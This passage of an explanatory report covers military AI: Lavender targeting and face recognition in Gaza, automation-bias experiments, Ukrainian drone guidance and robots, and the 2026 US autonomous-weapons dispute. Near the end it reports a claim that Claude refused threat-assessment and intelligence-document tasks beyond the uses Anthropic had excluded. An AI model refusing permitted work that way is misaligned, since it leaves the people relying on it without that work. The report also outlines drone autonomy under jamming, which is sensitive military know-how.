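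The army has also used automated identification on the ground. Its soldiers photographed displaced people at checkpoints, and in early 2024 it uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud for face recognition, according to Guardian reporting cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* (2026). The software compared faces with military databases and flagged suspected militants. The New York Times reported in March 2024 that face recognition in Gaza had led soldiers to detain civilians by mistake. Unlike people bombed at home, those wrongly detained may be able to prove who they are.

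By August 2026 the army had examined only about 150 cases, few compared with the number of strikes, and no senior officer had faced trial, according to TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, which summarizes +972 Magazine's reporting. TRT is Turkey's state broadcaster and strongly hostile to Israel, so the figures need independent confirmation.

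### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence suggests it is wrong. Horowitz and Kahn, the former Pentagon advisers, tested it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. After giving a first answer, some received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer.

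The effect depended on how much people knew about AI. Those who knew the least were slightly inclined to distrust the machine. People who knew a little more were the most likely to defer to it too readily, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, participants' self-confidence, and whether the adviser was described as highly competent also mattered. Officers who learned that Lavender was 90 percent accurate had received such a description.

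Later in 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues published *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, which describes a test closer to a decision to kill. Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which was which and decide whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. After their first answer, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answers in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

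Neither experiment reproduces the work of an intelligence officer. The participants were ordinary adults, and nobody died if they were wrong. Training might make soldiers more careful, but fatigue and pressure from superiors could make them less careful. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that the problem is worse when a system does not show how it reached its answer, because the user cannot notice a faulty inference. The experiments also can't establish that bias explains B.'s behaviour, since he knew the program made mistakes and, by his account, the army had told him to proceed anyway.

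### Twenty seconds or twenty minutes

The following example shows how review time affects an army's output. It applies two review times to a list of 37,000 names and assumes that officers work eight-hour shifts without breaks.

| | 20 seconds per name | 20 minutes per name |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews per officer per hour | 180 | 3 |
| Reviews per officer per shift | 1,440 | 24 |
| Officer-hours for 37,000 names | About 206 | About 12,333 |
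| Time for 50 officers to finish | About half a day | About 31 days |

Fifty officers could therefore have spent 20 minutes on each name and finished within a month. That would have been slow for a government demanding immediate results, but possible for an army of Israel's size.

B. said that he handled dozens of names a day. If that meant 60, he spent 20 minutes in total on the checks, or 20 seconds each, while an eight-hour shift would have allowed eight minutes for each. He presumably had other duties, but the shortage of time was at least partly a choice about priorities. Another officer told Abraham that "you don't want to invest manpower and time" in a junior militant. Human Rights Watch argues that an army cannot excuse a failure to verify targets by citing time pressure that it created.

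Approval is a real decision only if the reviewer has evidence, apart from the machine's conclusion, that could lead him to say no. More time alone doesn't provide that. An officer who stares at a score for 20 minutes learns nothing new, while the drone pilot in Chula Vista needed only moments to see that a supposed gun was a cigarette lighter. An army could test its review process by recording how often reviewers reject names. If it expects ten errors in every hundred names and its reviewers reject only one in a hundred, most of the errors are getting through. It could also slip known mistakes into the list and count how many the reviewers catch.

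B. called himself a stamp, but he defended the statistical approach, saying he trusted it more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. A grieving soldier may judge badly, but the alternative to Lavender was the older procedure of gathering evidence on each person. Lavender also left the most consequential choices to people in the same state of mind, including where to set the threshold and how many civilians a strike could kill.

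In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that AI made mass bombing look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. On this view, approval was useful to the army even if the reviewer added nothing, because it put a person's name to each target. If he means that commanders designed the procedure for this purpose, his argument goes further than the evidence. But a record of 1,000 approvals looks the same whether each took seconds or minutes, unless the army also records how long each review took and what evidence the reviewer saw.

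### What an operator can still refuse

A soldier in the Gaza operations room can decline to fire, the soldier in the Al-Aroub tower can decline to select anyone, and an intelligence officer can reject a name. But much of what made soldiers hesitate in Moscow and Tunisia is missing. The gun operator sees a figure on a screen, and nobody in the crowd can reach him to argue or get in his way. The intelligence officer may know the target only by a score and the sound of a voice. B. said of Lavender that "the machine did it coldly. And that made it easier."

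Fast approvals also leave less room for delay, which was the most effective form of refusal in Seoul. Colonel Kim could hold up the helicopters by asking what they were for. An officer who spent 20 minutes asking why each name was on the list would clear three an hour while his colleagues cleared 180. His superiors would soon notice and could give his share of the list to someone else.

Kim also mattered because the flight needed his approval specifically. Any trained officer can check whether a voice is male, and a commander with several operators in one room can give control of a gun to another operator without sending a soldier to the fence. Rejecting a single target also did little to slow the campaign. One of Abraham's sources said that when a strike fell through, officers moved on, because "you have another 36,000 waiting". Many reviewers refusing together could have caused a delay,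 but the army would have lost little by dropping a check that only established the target's sex.

The people with more power over the campaign were those who set Lavender's threshold, loaded names into the tracking program or flew the aircraft. Some of them held fairly junior ranks. One officer told Abraham that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative. Looking back, he thought it had been a serious decision, and he said senior officers did not make such decisions.

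## Ground robots and self-guiding drones in Ukraine

Hamas disabled the remote guns on the Gaza fence partly by attacking their communications. In Ukraine, both armies attack each other's radio links every day, and both have moved some of the pilot's work into software aboard the drone. Ukraine also sends ground robots on thousands of missions a month. Its commanders want to take soldiers out of direct combat because Russia has far more troops, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with officers and manufacturers. So far the machines have let many soldiers leave the most dangerous places, but they still need large crews.

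### How last-stage guidance works

A typical Ukrainian attack drone is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that the pilot steers by watching live video from its camera. Last-stage guidance is software that flies the final approach after the pilot has chosen a target. CSIS describes the steps for the VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems:

1. The pilot enters a PIN code to unlock the targeting function and flies the drone towards the front by hand.
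2. The screen shows how badly jamming is affecting the signal. If the link fails, a cruise control holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area.
3. The pilot finds a target in the video and locks the software onto it.
4. The software flies the drone into the target. If the link still works, the pilot can adjust the course slightly, perhaps towards a tank's thinnest armour. If the link is dead, the drone carries on alone.

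The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a similar module for $50 to $100. One algorithm tracks the target while another handles the flying.

Under the Pentagon's definitions, such a drone is semi-autonomous because a person selects the individual target. The pilot can refuse to lock on, but once the drone has locked on and lost its link, nobody can call it back, even if a civilian car pulls up beside the tank.

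Some newer drones may have more autonomy. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) reports the defence ministry's account of drones that operators fly to a designated area, where software takes over navigation and targeting. "Targeting" could mean that the software steers the drone to a particular building the operator has already chosen, which is last-stage guidance over a longer distance, or that it chooses among whatever it finds there, which would make the drone an autonomous weapon system.

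Russia may already have tested drones that select targets without an operator's approval. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes Russian drones that flew in groups of two to six and reportedly chose targets this way. Much of that account came from a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist, and the institute considered both sides' most advanced drones experimental.

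### Why jamming pushes both sides towards autonomy

Jammers drown out a drone's control signal with radio noise. Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, CSIS reports, and use larger ones to cover wider areas. Ukrainian jammers often cut off Ukrainian drones too.

A portable jammer breaks the link between pilot and drone during the final approach. A drone flying at 20 metres a second takes 15 seconds to cross the last 300 metres, and a pilot with no picture for that long will probably miss. Software can finish the approach only if it locks on to the target before the drone comes within the jammer's range. CSIS's interviewees put the lock-on distance at about a kilometre in combat, but a Ukrainian developer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War in 2025 said that FPV cameras could not recognize targets even at 500 metres.

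Software has to take over earlier in the flight when jamming covers a wide area. Ukraine's long-range drones cross a belt of Russian jammers about 60 kilometres wide by following planned routes of more than 1,000 points and comparing camera images with stored satellite images. Operators of one of these drones, the Lyutyi, still flew most of the final approach by hand at the time of CSIS's interviews. Each improvement in jamming gives engineers a reason to automate another part of the flight. If the link fails before the pilot has found a target, the next part to automate is the choice of target.

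Radio control has other weaknesses that software can overcome. Hills and buildings block signals, and CSIS's sources reported delays of two to three seconds. In that time a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres.

Drones can also resist jamming without autonomy. From 2024 Russia deployed drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio noise cannot affect, and Ukraine followed. The cable keeps a person in control until impact. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a Ukrainian technology executive, told Euromaidan Press that it had proved "far more effective" than AI-based targeting. But the amount of cable a drone can carry limits its range. Trench Art, a publication that covers the war, reports that AI guidance spread widely on short-range FPV drones from 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

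### Hit rates, and who supplied them

| Drone or pilot | Reported result | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Most FPV missions without guidance | 10–15% succeed | Frontline operators, to CSIS |
| Highly skilled pilots without guidance | 30–50% succeed | Frontline operators, to CSIS |
| Drones with guidance | 70–80% succeed | Military and company interviewees, to CSIS |
| Seven manufacturers' guided drones | Six hit a moving vehicle at least twice in three attempts | Ukraine's defence ministry |
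| Ukraine's Hornet drone | More than 80% succeed | A Russian Telegram channel |

CSIS says that guidance raises a strike's chance of success from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, making success three to four times as likely. That multiple is right only if the starting rate is near 20 percent. From 10 percent, the improvement would be seven- or eightfold. For the most skilled pilots, it would be between 1.4 and 2.7 times, so guidance helps ordinary pilots far more than experts.

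A better hit rate also saves labour. A crew that hits once in eight flights needs an average of eight drones per target, while one that hits three times in four needs 1.3. This is close to CSIS's report that units now often need one or two drones per target, down from eight or nine. Each drone still needs one operator, but each pilot can destroy about six times as many targets in the same number of flights.

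None of the figures in the table is an independent measurement from combat. Manufacturers want to sell guidance modules and officers want the government to buy them. ModernGhana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* takes the Hornet figure from a Russian analyst, who does not share those motives but may also exaggerate the threat to get commanders' attention.

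Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes its test in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* (September 2026). Each drone flew two kilometres, locked onto a lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and attacked with the pilot's hands off the controls. A drone that hits 70 percent of the time would pass such a test about 78 percent of the time, or five to six times out of seven. The result is therefore consistent with CSIS's figure, but it covers only one kind of target on a test range, and the scenario did not specify any jamming.

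The ministry also says that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since January, but it doesn't give the starting number. In 2024 Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the nearly two million it contracted that year. If the starting number was small, pilots could still be flying most strikes by hand after a tenfold rise.

The Institute for the Study of War concluded in June 2025 that neither army was using AI drones at scale. It cited footage of a Russian Lancet drone that locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer described the technology for short-range drones as "raw". Use has probably grown a lot since then, but the main evidence for the amount of growth is the ministry's own count.

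### The attack near Lyptsi

In the first week of December 2024, Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade attacked a Russian position near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with about 30 machines and no infantry in the assault itself. The Counteroffensive's *Inside the first ever all-drone assault by Ukraine* reconstructs the operation from interviews with officers. Commanders had given the units a week to organize it, and several participants expected it to fail. The crews rehearsed three times and started moving the machines into place 48 hours before the attack.

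About half a dozen ground robots took part, carrying explosives or machine guns. FPV drones attacked from the air, one with an assault rifle, while larger drones dropped munitions and others filmed. *Ukraine's First Robot-Only Assault*, from the state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, adds that one ground robot's explosion cleared trees that had hidden the Russian position from the drones. The attack lasted an hour or two. Mud gave the crews more trouble than Russian fire did. One robot got stuck on the way, and a gun turret bogged down coming back. Infantry then moved in and took the position.

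Fewer than 100 soldiers ran the operation, including pilots, planners, supply staff and support crews, but apparently not the infantry who occupied the position. That is at most about three people per machine, similar to the three to six whom CSIS counts behind an ordinary strike by a single small drone. Every machine had its own pilot, so the operator ratio was one.

Planning was a large part of the work. Five to seven people started the planning, and more joined for the rehearsals. They plotted exact routes for the ground robots on detailed aerial images, which they updated almost daily because one rainstorm could make a route impassable. The brigade's technicians programmed the radios and soldered damaged parts. The brigade was also looking for specialists in programming, radio physics and cybersecurity.

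The account depends heavily on the people who carried out the attack. An early outside report, the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 20, 2024* (2024), relied on a brigade spokesperson. CSIS confirms that soldiers operated the robots remotely throughout, an important limit on their autonomy.

Many people could have stopped the attack at Lyptsi or quietly sabotaged it. A pilot could have refused to fly, or a planner could have deliberately sent a robot into a crater and claimed the map was wrong. But these soldiers were defending their own country and wanted the operation to work, so the attack is weak evidence of what a crew would do if given an order it thought was wrong.

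### Surrender to a robot, and later claims

On 9 July 2025 another unit, the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade, announced that its machines had captured a fortified position and taken prisoners in the Kharkiv region. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First* (2025) reports that FPV drones and ground robots loaded with anti-tank mines attacked the Russian shelters. As another robot approached a wrecked dugout, the soldiers inside held up a piece of cardboard on which they had written that they wanted to surrender. Aerial drones guided the two survivors to Ukrainian lines. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* reports that infantry entered only after the surrender.

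The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian assault brigade captures Russian troops using only drones and robots* (2025) attributes its account to a statement by the brigade, which published video but did not say when the operation took place. If the details are right, the two men survived because an operator watching the video feed understood the sign and held back the explosives. Software that could only recognize a soldier or a dugout might have continued the attack.

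The brigade called this the first confirmed successful assault by unmanned machines alone, although Khartiia had claimed a similar first seven months earlier. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced another first, the capture of a position by robots and drones without infantry or Ukrainian casualties, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026). 404 Media could not identify which mission he meant (*Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots*).

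Robots have reportedly held ground as well. In *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, Kirichenko (2026) recounts the Ukrainian army's claim that one remotely controlled robot with a machine gun defended a position for 45 days. The robot was alone at the position, but a crew had to maintain and rearm it every 48 hours, or about 22 times in all.

A larger robot attack may have failed. Russian channels claimed that Russian forces had destroyed 28 ground robots near Lyman in late October 2026, most of them armed with grenade launchers. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) found no confirmation from Ukraine of the number or the outcome. It also points out that a robot's driver sees the ground through a low camera and benefits from a drone overhead, which requires a larger crew.

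### Mostly supply work

Ukraine's ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to defence ministry figures in The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The vast majority were supply runs. FPV drones have made roads near the front too dangerous for trucks, so robots carry loads of 200 to 300 kilograms instead.

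Robots are still rarely used for medical evacuation, though official statements often mention it alongside supply. Ukrainian soldiers quoted in UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) say robots account for no more than 0.3 percent of all evacuations.

Censor.NET's *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026) reports that the ministry had contracted more than 22,000 ground robots, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025. If all of them had been working in October, each would have averaged fewer than one and a half missions that month, so the number contracted is a poor guide to how many are in service. The mission count is also imperfect. For each successful mission they log, units earn points that they can exchange for equipment, which encourages them to record every trip and perhaps to choose easy ones.

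Russia also has many ground robots. Ukraine's defence ministry says Ukrainian drones destroyed or disabled 4,073 of them between January and 23 November 2026, according to Fraza's *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів* (2026). The ministry says specialists checked the strikes on video, but the figure is still Ukraine's own count of its enemy's losses.

The mission totals do not show how many robots each operator handles. The ministry reports a continuing need for trained operators, which suggests that their number still limits how many robots can be used. Automatic driving might reduce that need. In the mission UA.News describes, a robot travelled nearly 20 kilometres without an operator intervening, but soldiers had first scanned the route with a laser to build a three-dimensional model of it. They said the software let operators pay more attention to mines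 and enemy drones. One operator might eventually supervise several robots on familiar supply routes, but an assault over unmapped ground would be much harder to automate.

### From the front line to a city street

Drones in Ukraine guide themselves in the last stage of flight mainly because of radio jamming. Civilian crowds rarely jam radio links, so if a government used these machines on its own population, a pilot in a control room could keep the video feed all the way to the target and approve every use of force. If the government still let software choose targets, it would more likely be because it had too few operators or did not trust the ones it had.

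Choosing targets would be harder for a police robot in a city than for a military one near the front. Most of what moves near the front belongs to one army or the other, and a tank looks very different from a bus, while a person the police want looks like everyone else in the city. CSIS reports that even in eastern Ukraine, dense urban areas often confuse good sensors and well-trained operators.

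The share of a targeting program's flags that are correct depends on how common targets are among the people or vehicles it scans. Suppose software recognizes 90 percent of its targets and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else. Among 100 vehicles near the front, 95 of them hostile, it would flag about 86, almost all correctly. In a crowd of 10,000 that includes 20 wanted organizers, it would flag 18 of the organizers and about 100 other people, so only about 15 percent of its flags would be correct.

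ZIR, a Ukrainian guidance kit, is accurate to about 90 centimetres, according to its manufacturer. That is accurate enough for an explosive drone to hit a truck, but not to reliably single out one person in a crowd, where people stand closer together than that. Even if the drone hit the intended person, the explosion would hit several others.

Police tasks also differ from military ones. At Lyptsi the machines only had to destroy a position and frighten its defenders, and infantry still had to occupy it. The robot with the machine gun could hold its ground for 45 days by firing at anyone who approached. Police who hold a street usually have to let residents and ambulances through while keeping others out, so they have to talk to people and check what they say. To search a house, someone has to climb stairs, open cupboards and question whoever lives there. Robots that get stuck in mud would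 also have trouble on stairs, and a few residents could tip them over.

The July 2025 surrender comes closest to an arrest. Two men followed a drone, with no soldier beside them, to the soldiers who took them into custody, but they had just seen explosives destroy their shelters and had asked to surrender. If one had sat down and refused to move, the drone's operator could only have left him there, hurt him or killed him.

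This limit matters less to a government that is willing to kill. Firing on a crowd to clear it, as Chinese troops did on the way to Tiananmen Square in 1989, is more like destroying a military position than policing a street. Pilots could do much of this with explosive drones without going near the crowd. Governing the city afterwards would still require people to guard prisoners, staff checkpoints and search homes.

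Last-stage guidance could also make those pilots easier to replace. Flying an FPV drone by hand takes long practice, so a commander whose best pilots refuse an order may have nobody else who can carry it out. According to CSIS, soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day. A commander could then replace pilots who refused within a day.

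## The American dispute over autonomous weapons in 2026

In Ukraine, engineers have decided how much of a drone's flight to automate largely in response to radio jamming. American officials have more freedom to choose, and in 2026 they argued openly over who should decide. The Pentagon already had a policy that permits autonomous weapons once senior officials have reviewed them. President Donald Trump ordered the department to update that policy, and a Senate committee voted to write much of it into law. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to allow two military uses of its software and then fought the Pentagon in two courts.

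### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09, the source of the American definitions, allows autonomous weapons but requires that their design let the people in charge apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not specify what level is appropriate. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, which advises lawmakers. She reads the phrase as requiring human involvement in how, when, where and why forces use a weapon, but not manual control of it. On that reading, an officer could study an area and decide whether to send a weapon there, but the weapon could then pick its own targets without anyone being able to refuse a particular one.

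An autonomous weapon normally needs approval before formal development starts and again before forces use it in operations. The under secretary of defence for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking officer, take part in both approvals. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

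The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this review. It also exempts supervised autonomous weapons that protect bases, ships or vehicles from incoming attacks, provided they fire at objects and not at people, and autonomous systems that use non-lethal electronic means against equipment.

Even when a weapon needs the review, any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive it on grounds of "urgent military need". The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress's defence committees about each waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified notice that gives the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the rule does not require a second notice if a waiver lasts longer than expected.

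Several officials can reject a weapon during the review, but the president appoints all of them, and they judge a type of weapon rather than each use of it. The directive is the department's own policy, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

### The April doctrine and the June memorandum

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures by which American forces decide what to attack. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. A new chapter on the future describes today's systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions" and future ones as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move the person from "in the loop" to "on the loop". The chapter adds that the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous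 systems".

Other passages in the doctrine are more cautious. They warn against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, hold commanders responsible for obeying the law of war, and call for clear ethical guidelines but do not supply them. The doctrine does not approve any weapon, so a new autonomous weapon would still have to pass the directive's review or obtain a waiver.

When Bloomberg asked about the change, a Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing the present and the doctrine describes a possible future, so both can be accurate. But the official did not say which decisions are critical. If starting an operation is critical but choosing each target within it is not, the Pentagon could keep this promise while using highly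 autonomous weapons.

Trump signed his memorandum on 5 June. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported that it ordered the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. It required Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished the update or what it changed. An earlier law requires the department to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, but the briefing need not be public.

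According to Basumallik and colleagues, the memorandum says the update should ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". This could mean that human commanders must stay in charge of the software, or that the software must do what commanders order, whatever its supplier thinks. The second meaning was probably at least part of the intention, because the memorandum came three months after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic and also told officials to buy advanced models "from multiple vendors".

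### The 2027 defence bill

Congress sets policy for the Pentagon mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act, which it passes every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for 2027 on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would turn the directive's review into law and add requirements for the weapons themselves:

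- Operators must be able to supervise a system and receive enough data to monitor it.
- They must have a way to intervene or stop it, with a fail-safe that allows manual control.
- The system must keep records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets.
- The Pentagon must run an incident repository, a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The duty to provide a means of stopping a weapon could have large effects if the Pentagon applied it strictly. Operators cannot call back some Ukrainian drones once jamming cuts the radio link. A similar American drone might comply if its makers programmed it to abandon the attack when the link failed, but then an enemy could defeat it with a jammer, which the autonomy was supposed to prevent.

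Target records would help investigators learn why software picked a person or vehicle, but would be less helpful in showing how carefully a human approved the choice. The draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work under realistic conditions, yet the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

The headline of Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) overstates the draft bill. The draft forbids AI to launch nuclear weapons, but it forbids AI to use other lethal force only "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This repeats the directive's standard, so the draft still permits autonomous weapons. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

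The ban on spying has more to do with coercion at home. It would stop the military from using AI or autonomous technology to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States. The Arms Control Association found the ban's protections less specific than those in rival Democratic bills. Because the law would cover the armed forces, police departments could still buy the same technology.

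Two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, wrote the bill that the committee's text largely follows. The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) says that operators must always be able to switch off a deployed system by hand. But Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) quotes a memo that would require the override only "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". It is unclear whether the committee kept this limit. A threshold makes sense if the override exists only to correct errors, but less so if it is also supposed to let a person refuse, because a perfectly reliable weapon would still carry out an unlawful order.

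The House of Representatives passed its own defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The committee draft of that bill would give the Pentagon a year to update its autonomous weapons policy and would require procedures for identifying which human commanders or operators authorize, supervise and end each use of force. The Senate draft is much more detailed but does not mention the directive's waiver, so Basumallik and colleagues were unsure whether a deputy secretary could still set the rules aside.

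By mid-November the two chambers had not agreed on a final text, so the Senate's rules for autonomous weapons were still only a proposal. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) attributes the delay to disputes over total military spending and Iran, not autonomous weapons. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the bill and the defence budget at the same time, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new members take their seats in January.

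### A single command for robots

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters, led by a four-star officer, that would bring together drone programmes now scattered across the armed forces. He assigned its design to Project Agincourt, a team under Owen West, the head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) draws on the team's memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained. The memo sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for sending Trump a choice of commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin work.

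The plan would centralize decisions about purchasing, testing and training. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, an existing Pentagon office for unmanned systems already recommends where the services should invest and is developing a new way to buy drones, though the services keep most of the money. The Army has started its own version and wants to field autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems by fiscal year 2028.

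Vincent writes that Congress must authorize a new command of this kind by statute, but National Law Review says the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, citing Trump's re-establishment of Space Command in 2019 as a precedent. Both agree that Congress matters for the extra powers Hegseth wants over budgets and purchasing, and the Senate would have to confirm the commander. The November memo says that if Congress does not pass legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The Senate's defence bill would set up a similar command with its own budget line and career fields, but with narrower purchasing powers.

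The command's name suggests more autonomy than its mission statement, which covers "unmanned capabilities" and so includes remotely operated machines. Central purchasing also doesn't mean that every drone is controlled from one room. The career fields may have a larger effect on refusal. Robot operators who train together and depend on one headquarters for promotion could become a corps that a president can use without help from the rest of the armed forces. They could also become a bottleneck, because few other people could do their work if they refused. The Soviet plotters of 1991 depended in a similar way on a special operations group in Moscow.

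### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

While officials planned to buy more autonomous machines, Anthropic, one of the Pentagon's software suppliers, was trying to limit what they could do with its product, Claude, a language model that reads and writes text. Anthropic held a $200 million contract and was the first developer of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models to install them on the government's classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. NDTV reported that the military used Anthropic's tools in its operations against Iran, among other uses.

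Anthropic excluded two uses of Claude, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that a human should make the final decision to use force.

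Late in February 2026 Hegseth proposed invoking the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government. A few days later, on 27 February, he and Trump announced on social media that the government would stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, according to Huamani (2026) in *Judge*. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed from the department's systems within 180 days and forbade contractors to use them in Pentagon work.

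Anthropic sued twice that month, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued an injunction in March that temporarily blocked one designation, along with Trump's order to all federal agencies. The appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other while it considered the case. The two courts later reached opposite results:

| | San Francisco | Washington |
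|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court | Federal appeals court, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Final ruling | 27 August, for Anthropic | 25 September, for the Pentagon |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can be a supply-chain risk | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its opinions? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused the contract terms |

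Lin relied partly on what officials had said and done. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reports that they had complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin thought officials had contradicted themselves by calling the company a threat days after proposing to treat its product as essential, and she noted that the government was still discussing work on Anthropic's newer Mythos model. Officials had also suggested that the company could reach into Claude through a back door, but she found that it had no such access to models in national security systems. She also overturned final orders by eight other agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, to stop using Anthropic's products.

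The Washington court asked a narrower question. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulated its product by training Claude not to do certain things, and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Claude would fail at a task the department considered lawful and necessary. The judges accepted that the company might have "noble intentions". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress meant.

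Her objection has some force, since nearly every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and on the majority's reading any of these developers could qualify as a risk. The law also requires the secretary to find that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But courts usually defer to the Pentagon on such judgments, so these requirements may not protect a supplier much.

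The September ruling concerned a different law from Lin's, so it did not overturn her decision. It allows the Pentagon to keep Claude off its systems and out of its contractors' defence work, but does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government. Axios expected the government to appeal against Lin's decision, and Anthropic said it was considering seeking further review of the September ruling, which it lost. It is unclear whether either side has done so.

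### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters choose and can remove the officials who set military policy, but not the executives of a software company. Commanders also need to know before an operation that their tools will work. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to the Pentagon, says that according to the court record, Claude refused requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages that described violence. If that account is right, the restrictions had spread beyond the two uses in dispute, since none of those tasks necessarily involves mass surveillance or an autonomous weapon. Anthropic developed a separate version, Claude Gov, to handle more national security work.

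The Pentagon also says it has no plans for either excluded use. According to Newswav, its spokesman Sean Parnell said the department has "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and does not want weapons that work without human involvement. On this account, the Pentagon objected to asking a company's permission, even for things it did not intend to do.

But this argument works only if the law sets firm limits, and for autonomous weapons the main limit is a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite or waive. A supplier that accepts "all lawful uses" therefore agrees in advance to whatever the department later permits itself. The argument would be stronger if Congress passed the Senate's rules, because elected legislators would then set the limits and the Pentagon could not remove them on its own.

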